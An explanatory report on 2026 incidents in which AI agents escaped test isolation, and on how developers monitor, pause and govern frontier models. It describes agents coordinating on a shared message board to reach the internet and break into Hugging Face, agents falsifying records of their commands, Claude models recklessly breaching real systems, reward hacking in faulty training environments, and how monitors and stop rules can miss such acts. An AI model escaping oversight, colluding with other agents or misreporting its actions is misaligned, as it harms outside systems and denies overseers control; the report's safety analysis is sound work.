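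Both barriers failed when the agents used a shared internal service to leave each other messages and reach the internet. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what followed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents ran code on its servers and obtained some private data.

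The agents were trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents mainly wanted to look up solutions online. METR concludes that they mostly wanted to learn how the automated marking worked. They already had a way to produce the answers, but expected the marking program to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

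Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few refused to take part for that reason. But of the 533 agents that METR counted as active on the board before the attack, more than 90% soon joined in.

OpenAI already used monitors that read a model's written reasoning on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had by then improved its monitoring with hindsight from the incident. METR did not check the estimate, since the effectiveness of safeguards was outside the scope of its investigation.

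Staff had also received warnings without any of these monitors. According to OpenAI's August technical report, in late May an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the same kind of activity in an earlier ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it. On 5 July, after the shared service failed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in there, OpenAI linked it to its agents.

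Better detection might have achieved little if the people who received the alerts still had no clear rule for stopping a run. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the message board was, even though other staff had seen one in May.

The size of the test made isolation harder, because isolation that almost never fails for one agent can still be inadequate for thousands. Suppose 20,000 agents each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. An agent that finds a route can then share it with the others, as happened in July.

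### Anthropic's four incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. When OpenAI restricted Astra in August, three companies were known to have been breached, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*. The models were told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the test environments to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

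In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned rather than blaming the mistake alone. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic did not find that they had tried to conceal anything in any of the four cases.

This diagnosis adds a danger to the usual worry about evaluation awareness, which is that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in ordinary use. In these cases, the models treated real systems as part of a test and behaved worse than they should have. Telling a model that nothing around it is real may help testers see its full abilities, but if the isolation fails, the model has one less reason to be cautious.

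The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers. They range from breaking out of test environments to faking results, so the count is weak evidence of how often models escape, but it makes the July incident harder to treat as an isolated event at one company.

### Isolation and monitoring

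After July, OpenAI moved high-risk code into virtual machines, which separate it more completely from the computers it runs on. It also put two independent layers of network controls around that code, so that one failure should not give it access to the internet. OpenAI is developing ways to test these barriers with its own models.

Researchers told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The agents that escaped in July did so partly through previously unknown flaws, and fixing those flaws does not remove others that a stronger model might find. Developers therefore need a second safeguard for when isolation fails.

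OpenAI's second protection is monitoring. Detectors that need little compute inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a fragment of text), and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough automated systems. In August, OpenAI began requiring this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation. For Astra, the requirement covers any use of the model with tools.

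OpenAI's monitoring requires roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. A leading company can afford that, but it is enough to tempt a competitor to skip monitoring. Running the thorough investigators on everything would presumably take much more computing power, but running them only on episodes flagged by the first detectors means they never see what those detectors miss. If the detectors catch 90% of dangerous episodes and the investigators recognise 90% of those, the system catches 81%, and better investigators could raise that to at most 90%.

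Monitoring also depends on accurate records. METR found evidence in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts that agents had falsified the record of what a command did. These were small experiments, and the agents' preparations remained visible. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately see, but METR reports altered outputs in the transcripts it received. Either way, a monitor that reads only the recorded commands would be easier to fool than one that also reads the model's reasoning.

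### How quickly a company can stop a run

OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity. If an alert is among the most severe, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The second limit may matter more than the monitors. On 27 June, staff could let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would have had to show that a severe alert was wrong to let it continue. The rule still works only if someone classifies the alert as severe and staff are willing to interrupt expensive work when they are unsure.

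On 20 September, an agent in training on a search task exploited a network configuration error to send a question to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI publishes three-stage safety measures for AI in development* (2026). The news article does not say whether the alert was in the most severe category, so OpenAI may have followed its rule for responding to alerts. Even so, a breach of the barrier between a model and the internet calls for a quick decision.

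OpenAI has since built a central "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It acts on the systems that run the model, so researchers do not have to build a stop function into every program. If the Control Room becomes unavailable, output from frontier research models also stops.

In September, however, most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. The incident lasted more than two hours, so cutting 35 seconds to zero would have made almost no difference. OpenAI now stops a research run automatically when its monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. This removes the human delay for that kind of breach, but people still have to decide whether to stop a run when the breach is less obvious.

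### A review before each wider use

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages in a model's life, with different safeguards for each. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it for real work outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
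| External deployment | Individuals and organisations use it widely | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation of misuse |

OpenAI now tests a model before employees can use it outside isolation, a stage where this important check was missing. The tests cover the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, and how easily monitors can follow what it is doing. Some look for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay past work from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the new model behaves in the same situations.

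A model gains much more access when it moves from isolation to internal use. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, it can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI says that alignment alone cannot yet be relied on during research, but it relies on alignment more once the model leaves isolation. Further safety training between the two stages partly justifies this, and OpenAI monitors all internal use of frontier models. The scheme still depends heavily on the tests used to decide when a model is ready, and an earlier internal deployment exposed failures that OpenAI's tests had missed.

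A review before internal use also comes too late to prevent harm during training. OpenAI addressed this in September with draft guidelines for safety cases. It wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and investigations of misaligned behaviour.

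A safety case for a training run could claim that the isolation will hold, that monitors will detect an escape if it fails, and that staff can stop the run before serious harm occurs. OpenAI could support the first claim with simulated attacks, the second with planted examples of bad behaviour, and the third with timed drills.

OpenAI tests its isolation barriers by having its strongest existing models attack them. The model in training may become stronger than those models, so barriers that withstand the attacks might still fail to contain it. The company would need to repeat the attacks as training progresses, using recent versions of the new model, and decide beforehand which results would make it stop.

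### Anthropic's argument about misaligned models

Anthropic published a fuller argument of this kind about its existing models in its August 2026 Risk Report. The report's "low" rating for the risk from misaligned models rests largely on the claims that the models are unlikely to have the goal of causing a catastrophe and that they would have trouble causing one secretly.

If these claims were independent, either could make up for a mistake in the other. With a 5% chance that a model has dangerous aims and a 5% chance that it could hide them well, the chance of both would be 0.25%. But a model that can hide its aims may also pass the tests that look for them, so the first estimate is no more reliable than the second. If every model with dangerous aims could also hide them, the chance of both would be 5%, which is 20 times as high.

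Anthropic acknowledges much of this dependence, saying that undetected evaluation awareness or strong covert abilities would weaken its case. Saying so makes the argument easier to check, because readers can see that evidence of strong covert abilities would undermine much of it at once.

The July and August incidents suggest that models' inability to hide their actions helps only if someone is watching and can intervene in time. Anthropic found no concealment in its own four cases, yet harm still occurred. Reckless behaviour by a model that takes a real system for a simulation also falls between the honest mistakes that the Risk Report excludes and the deliberate plots that it covers, though it may harm the system's owner just as much.

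### What a simulated repeat of July can show

OpenAI built a test from the hardest ExploitGym tasks to see whether its models would repeat the July behaviour. It placed tempting targets around the assigned task and recorded whether a model tried to compromise them. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The test ran without active cybersecurity safeguards, so the figures measure the models' behaviour rather than the strength of OpenAI's protections.

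The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is worrying on its own. OpenAI attributes most of the July attack to its internal research model, but the test shows that a model OpenAI had released would often do something similar under comparable conditions.

Astra's result is evidence of improvement. If Astra had still gone for the targets half the time, OpenAI would have known it had not fixed a problem it already understood. Astra also solved some of the tasks legitimately, so it did not avoid the targets merely by giving up on every task.

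A result of zero failures is less informative about rare behaviour, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the number of runs. With no failures in 300 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% at the 95% confidence level. In a test with 20,000 agents, about 200 would go for the wrong targets at that rate, and it took only one agent to start the main message board in July.

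Fixing the July behaviour would also not necessarily fix what caused it. OpenAI had been training its models to respect restrictions and stay within their tasks, and Astra might have learned to do this generally or only in situations like the test. It might also have recognised the targets as bait. Small changes in the setup can have large effects. OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's production instructions and software could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

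OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one. A harder test would use unfamiliar tasks, groups of agents that can influence one another, and temptations that OpenAI's training did not cover. Outside testers could keep some of these scenarios secret until the model was finished, so that neither the developers nor the model could prepare for them.

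## The decision to hold back training or release

When a company finds that a model's safeguards are inadequate, holding back training or release is the only protection left in the chain. The head of the company usually has to order this while customers, investors and staff are waiting for the model.

### Who decides, and who can overrule them

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a staff committee called the Safety Advisory Group recommends whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and the board can "reverse a decision". Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who then told the board. At Google DeepMind, a responsible internal body has to accept the remaining risk before an external release.

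A power to reverse a decision is weaker than a power to approve one. A board can stop a release by withholding approval if its approval is required, but if it can only reverse the decision, it has to overrule its own chief executive, possibly after customers have started using the model.

GovAI explains that under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report when Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. The Trust's members have no financial stake in Anthropic, and the Trust can appoint directors. Since version 3.2, it can also request an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer.

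This clause is the closest thing in the three frameworks to a veto held by people who don't profit from a release. But it applies only when Anthropic relies on the comparison with its rivals. If the company concludes that the risk is low whatever its rivals do, it doesn't need the Trust's approval under this clause.

The frameworks are vaguer about what ends a hold. OpenAI's rule for Critical models halts development until the company has specified safeguards that it judges good enough. When OpenAI paused training in September 2026, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press), but almost any new safeguard would count as additional.

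Anthropic set more precise conditions a month earlier, after pausing some of its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), some high-risk environments would stay paused until staff had reviewed them by hand, and others until an improved monitor was ready. An outsider with access to the records could check whether either had happened.

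### Clauses that respond to rivals

A company can also avoid a hold by lowering the standard its safeguards have to meet. Anthropic's first policy allowed this only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. According to GovAI, the second version, in 2024, widened the exception to let the company relax its safeguards if another developer "will pass, or be on track to imminently pass" one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In return, Anthropic promised to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

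OpenAI's clause has more conditions. The company must "rigorously confirm" that another developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must also judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI could meet it with filters that stop 61% of attacks if a rival's stop 60%. Most of the protection comes from the condition about overall risk, which OpenAI assesses itself.

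The argument for such clauses is sensible when the danger is misuse. If an attacker can get the same help from another company's model, strict filters at one company inconvenience its legitimate users and stop very few attacks. The argument is much weaker for harm that a model causes on its own initiative. Suppose a rival is running a model with a 1% chance of escaping and causing a disaster. Running a second model with the same independent chance raises the chance of a disaster to about 2%. A clause that treats both kinds of danger alike is therefore too permissive.

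In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic changed its default safeguards. Previously it started with demanding safeguards and could lower them if its competitors did less. Now it starts with weaker ones and adopts stronger ones if its competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. It also promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards when there is strong evidence that they work better and the cost is comparable. If nobody knows how careful the other companies are, the weaker safeguards now stay in place, whereas the stricter ones did before.

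### Why a promise to hold is hard to keep

A company that considers only its own losses will hold a model back when

s × H > C

Here H is the expected harm from going ahead, s is the share of that harm the company would bear, and C is what the delay would cost it. Suppose releasing a model would cause $2 billion of expected harm. The company would bear 5% of that, or $100 million, through lawsuits and lost customers, and waiting for better safeguards would cost it $500 million. If nobody else loses from the delay, the world as a whole gains $1.5 billion when the company waits, but the company loses $400 million.

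Its leaders may care about strangers as well as shareholders. In this example, they would wait if they counted at least a quarter of the total harm ($500 million out of $2 billion). But they also estimate the harm themselves. If they persuade themselves that it is only $1 billion, they would have to count at least half of it before they would wait.

The same company could have sincerely promised to wait. Suppose that two years earlier it saw a 20% chance that the rule would ever require it to wait. The expected cost of keeping the promise was 0.2 × $400 million, or $80 million. If the promise brought $150 million worth of goodwill from recruits, customers and regulators, the company's expected net gain from making it was $70 million.

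By the time the rule requires the company to hold back, the company has already enjoyed most of that goodwill. Keeping the promise now costs $400 million, and breaking it might cost $100 million in lost trust, so the company would save $300 million by breaking it. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that was best in advance is no longer best when it has to be carried out. Recruits and regulators who foresee the problem will trust the promise less from the start, so a company that wants the goodwill can gain by making the promise hard to break.

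A company could make its promise to hold back worth keeping by accepting a penalty for breaking it. In the example, a fine of more than $300 million, on top of the lost trust, would be enough. The company could also give the decision to people who would not bear the cost of waiting, or reduce that cost by building the safeguards before it needs them. Each of these works better if outsiders can verify whether the condition for a hold has been met. Otherwise, the company can avoid holding back without formally breaking its promise by deciding that the condition hasn't been met.

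A compulsory notice period for changes to the policy would be cheaper. Suppose that any weakening took effect only a year after the company announced it. If the chance that the rule would force a hold were still 20% at that point, dropping the rule would save an expected $80 million but cost $100 million in trust, so the company would keep it. Above 25%, dropping the rule would save more than it cost, so the notice period would have to be long enough that the company could not yet see the hold coming when it had to announce the change. The company would also have to be prevented from deleting the notice period itself, which probably means putting it in a contract or a law.

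### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's policy is the best-documented promise to hold back training or release. The old wording, quoted by GovAI, was a "public commitment" not to build or release any model that could cause a catastrophe unless measures were in place to keep the risk acceptable. Under that commitment, Anthropic would pause if a model was about to reach the next safety level before the matching protections were ready.

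Early in the policy's life, Anthropic changed a rule that conflicted with its work. In 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It explained that the extra time had made the tests better, then extended the interval to six months. The lapse was trivial and put nobody in danger, and the company deserves credit for disclosing it.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0, which removed the language about pausing and took effect the same day. The new version turned the demanding protections, such as security that could stop leading state hacking agencies, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic still makes some more modest promises that hold regardless of what others do. It will keep at least its ASL-3 protections for chemical and biological weapons, describe its monitoring once a model could carry out serious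 sabotage, and pursue its published safety goals once a model reaches the threshold for automated research. Anthropic also retains a narrow commitment to delay, which covers some models it has itself judged "highly capable". GovAI finds it unclear whether the company would pause if it could not meet its remaining promises.

The Risk Report and the Frontier Safety Roadmap were meant to compensate. Anthropic can use a Risk Report to tell the public that the danger from the whole industry is unacceptably high, while continuing to train its own models. This is more candid than saying nothing, though a reader might reasonably ask why a company that believed this would continue.

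Readers of version 3.0 wondered whether Anthropic could still pause development. In April, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause "in any circumstances in which we deem them appropriate", and added that this had also been true under version 3.0. The clarification was harmless, but a company can pause whether or not its policy says so. The 2023 wording had value because it suggested that Anthropic would pause even when it didn't want to.

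### The argument over removing it

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defends the change mainly as a response to a collective action problem. He argues that the danger from AI depends on what every leading developer does. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The last link of the chain covers whether one company's restraint helps in that situation, but a company that expects holding back to achieve nothing is unlikely to go through with it.

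Karnofsky's second argument is that Anthropic may have made its own testing more honest by weakening the response it had promised. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would bring expensive obligations or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. The argument has force because the tests had become a matter of judgement by early 2026, and incentives can easily sway judgement. But a weaker incentive remains, since concluding that a model is "highly capable" can still bring outside review and sometimes a delay.

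The old policy had also promised protections that nobody knew how to provide. Karnofsky stresses how much effort ASL-3 took and says that nobody can currently achieve security against the most capable states. A pause that depended on such security could have lasted for years.

Oliver Habryka, who has long criticised the strategy of relying on such policies, objects mostly to how Anthropic presented the promise. He says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company like Odysseus tied to the mast, so that it could not change course later. He argues that Anthropic was only ever going to pause if its leaders thought a pause was a good idea at the time, because otherwise they would change the policy. He therefore thinks Anthropic should have called the document a statement of its current intentions.

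Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. But he says his earlier writing on if-then commitments discussed escape clauses and looked to regulation to make the commitments effective. He also argues that anyone should expect a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. Other critics answer that people made career decisions because they believed the company would stop.

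Habryka also thinks the hope of conditional pauses drew talent and money away from campaigning for direct limits on AI development. Karnofsky thinks little was lost, because there was even less political appetite for those limits.

Mowshowitz's general objection to changing a rule when an event is pending fits this case closely. Anthropic rewrote the policy just as it was struggling to rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds. In the terms of the earlier example, the chance that the rule would bind had risen well above the point at which a company gains by dropping it. This doesn't prove the company's motive, but the change came when outsiders had most reason to doubt that motive.

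According to GovAI, Anthropic could have kept the commitment and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. GovAI prefers the last option because using the escape clause would have rewarded Anthropic for arguing that its models added little risk, whether or not they did. GovAI had doubted that Anthropic would ever really pause, but it thinks a pause would have been a credible sign of danger that could have moved others to act. It thinks a Risk Report describing an unacceptable risk will not have the same effect.

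Those three options leave out a promise small enough to keep. Anthropic could have committed to a hold of fixed length, or to a board vote before any release above a certain capability level. GovAI suggests such a vote, along with minimum staffing for the company's safety goals. Karnofsky is probably right that an open-ended pause for the sake of unattainable security would not have lasted, but that is a better reason to shorten the promise than to remove it.

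### The holds of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly held models back in the months that followed. The table lists ten holds from 2026. Companies rarely name the rule they are applying, so the last column compares each hold with the published policy.

| When | What the company held | Length | Trigger | Did its framework require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic: general release of Mythos-class models | About four months | Hacking ability | No, the policy has no cybersecurity threshold |
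| April | Anthropic: changes to training environments | About a month | Faulty environments | No |
| 12 June to 1 July | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 19 days | Government order after a jailbreak | No |
| July | OpenAI: internal access to a model for long tasks | Not stated | Failures during internal use | Not clearly |
| August | Anthropic: cybersecurity tests and high-risk training environments | Up to several weeks, longer for some environments | Break-ins during tests | No |
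| August | OpenAI: some training, and much of the work on Astra | Two weeks for some training, longer for Astra | Hugging Face break-in and a possible Critical threshold | Partly |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI: training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | An agent reached an outside chatbot | Arguably, for models rated Critical |
| September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Not stated | Concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Arguably |
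| Autumn | Anthropic: general release of new frontier models | Not stated | Misuse filters below its standard | Possibly |
| 30 November | Anthropic: training of its next model | At least six weeks | No specific incident | No |

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, later said that Anthropic had had models of this class since February but released one generally only in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, quotes him as saying that this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

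Amodei was defending the company against a critic, and four months probably overstates the delay, because any new model needs some time for testing. Even so, this is the clearest case of a company holding back a model because of what it could do. Anthropic's framework has no threshold for cyber operations, the field in question. Version 3.0 had removed the policy's references to them in the same month that the company first had the model.

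In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments. The freeze attracted less attention but may have done more to change how its models behave. The company had been producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and some rewarded cheating. In February, it had thrown away three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer.

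Anthropic later tested what such faults can do by training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports removing bad environments, but it is an extreme comparison and can't show how much the one-month freeze contributed. Some faulty environments still got through afterwards, in some cases because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Those reviewers were making small decisions not to hold, far below the level at which any framework assigns responsibility.

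The government-ordered suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the only hold in the table that a company did not choose. Access returned on 1 July, according to dates reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026). The episode shows that an outside order can stop a commercial product at once, even if the company disagrees with the reasons.

After its models broke into real systems in the summer, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and stopped higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company had previously argued that advancing capabilities created no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules. OpenAI also held back work in August because of the Hugging Face break-in and the possibility that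 Astra had reached the Critical threshold.

**OpenAI's September pause.** OpenAI's isolation remained unreliable after the August hold. After an agent in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. It restarted on 1 October.

OpenAI has since moved frontier training into offline environments and used its strongest models to attack the barriers. *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These serious findings suggest that the work was needed, and that a hold should end when the barriers have withstood this kind of attack, not merely when new safeguards have been added.

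During the same pause, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and the company wanted to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Beaumont quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Unless OpenAI publishes that standard, outsiders can't tell whether the next version meets it.

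Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic plans to use the time to protect the model's weights and improve alignment, and is moving more than 100 further employees from building models to safety and security work.

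*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reported that, according to Amodei, no particular incident had prompted the decision and the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Anthropic may extend the delay if it is dissatisfied with its progress in January. This hold is unusually early. It comes before the model exists, so it avoids the dangers of training as well as those of release.

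Amodei disclosed two other holds in the same essay. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse filters "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. It had also limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The paused releases follow the framework's logic more closely than anything else in the table, because the company tested its safeguards, found them inadequate and withheld the models. But Anthropic has not said which of its published rules, if any, required the pause.

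The financial cost may be lower than companies fear. Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the November announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One morning's price is weak evidence, especially for a company that had been public for less than two weeks and was the subject of rumours about a breakthrough in code-breaking, but it still counts against the idea that investors will punish any delay. They might react differently to a six-month delay.

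### Thresholds or incidents

OpenAI's August hold was the only one for which a company named a published capability threshold as a cause, and an incident was the other cause. Most of the other holds followed something a model had already done or a fault staff had found. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of its capability, but not because of a threshold in the company's policy.

The table may understate what thresholds achieve. Companies have no duty to announce every delay, and a framework that works well produces few holds, because staff finish the safeguards in time. Anthropic's delay in November came 25 days after METR found that the company's July models might have crossed the threshold for AI research, so evidence about capabilities could have influenced the decision even though no rule required it. There were also other pressures. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI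 training following rogue agent hacks* that some people in the industry credited the summer pauses to an open letter in which more than 1,100 AI company employees asked for a way to slow development.

An incident is a more effective trigger partly because it raises the loss the company itself expects from carrying on. In the earlier example, the company expected to bear $100 million of the harm, while delay would cost it $500 million. A public break-in brings investigations, lawsuits and worried customers. If these raise the company's expected loss to $600 million, holding back becomes cheaper than carrying on. An incident also settles whether the danger is real, which a test result near a threshold often can't do.

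But a company that waits for incidents depends on getting a warning from small failures before a large one happens. Agents that escape from tests have provided such warnings, but the first clear sign that a model had helped someone build a biological weapon could be an outbreak. Thresholds matter most for dangers of that kind, and none of the holds in the table was a response to a model crossing a biology threshold.

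Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, wants "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Amodei moved in that direction in November, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) he still calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, a condition that depends entirely on the company's own belief.

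Under its other new rule, Anthropic will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. The wait doesn't depend on anyone deciding that the model is dangerous, so Anthropic can't get around it by avoiding that finding or reinterpreting a threshold. An auditor would need only two dates to check it. But two weeks is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants legislators to require for significantly more powerful models, and Anthropic can abandon the trial at any time.

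## OpenAI's Astra: the chain followed from trigger to release

Astra is the first model OpenAI designated Critical, so its release was the first full test of the company's strictest rule. OpenAI launched the model less than four weeks after publicly warning about it.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| July | Stopped research runs in which models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet | Hugging Face break-in |
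| July or August | Paused some frontier training for two weeks | Hugging Face break-in |
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that fell short of new security controls | Astra might be Critical |
| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold and announced that it would extend its framework | Both |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run | New safety and security requirements were in place |
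| 1 September | Designated Astra Critical | Further tests |
| 3 September | Released Astra with its strongest cyber functions restricted | OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient |

### A trigger that fired on doubt

In early August, OpenAI's tests showed that Astra had become much better at coding and hacking. On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it announced this the next day. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and encrypted weights, and let the rest continue.

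The framework's rule for development applies to a model that "reaches" the Critical threshold. OpenAI did not say that Astra had reached it until 1 September, but it acted as if Astra had while it was still unsure. If the company had waited for confirmation, work without the new protections could have continued for another 25 days. The formal designation stopped very little, because by then the new controls were in place and the large training run had restarted.

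The weakness was that the trigger, although it came well before release, probably came some time after the model could have done damage inside the company. Nobody knows when during training Astra acquired these abilities, and before 7 August OpenAI did not require monitoring of all the model's tool use.

### What the break-in caused and what the threshold caused

Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face, but the attack overlapped with OpenAI's handling of Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, gives the clearest account of which measures each prompted. After the break-in, OpenAI imposed strict controls on training and testing in general. When it then found that Astra might be Critical, it added protections for stronger models, including encrypting Astra's saved versions and monitoring all its tool use.

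The cause of the longest delay, to the large training run for future versions of Astra, is less clear. OpenAI held the run back while it set higher standards for the training environment. On 18 August the company attributed its slowdown to the break-in, the evidence about Astra and rapid progress in its own research. It also told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). That may be true, but a company also has an incentive to present its response to an accident as part of a plan.

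The break-in probably made it easier for OpenAI to act on the threshold. By 7 August, the company had already interrupted its research and begun rebuilding its isolation measures, so pausing more work was a smaller step. Its staff had also just learned how badly they could misjudge a model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said monitors were not watching the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what it could do. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a threshold would achieve without a recent incident.

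OpenAI also decided to change its rules just as a model was reaching the top threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes the framework as mostly dating from 2023. Unlike Anthropic in February, OpenAI kept the old rules in force while it worked on the new ones, and the changes it described added safeguards. But it released its first Critical model under a framework it had said was too narrow for what was coming.

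### The evidence that Astra was Critical

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried. OpenAI warns that the score may be inflated because Astra could have learned about these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that instead.

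OpenAI therefore built a newer set from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took full control of the target far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far fewer tokens. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. These results are better evidence than the perfect score because Astra could not have memorised the answers.

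The most direct evidence came from experts who gave Astra a goal and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra produced a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours. The experts then noticed that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also attacked the core of a hardened operating system, going from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

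Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

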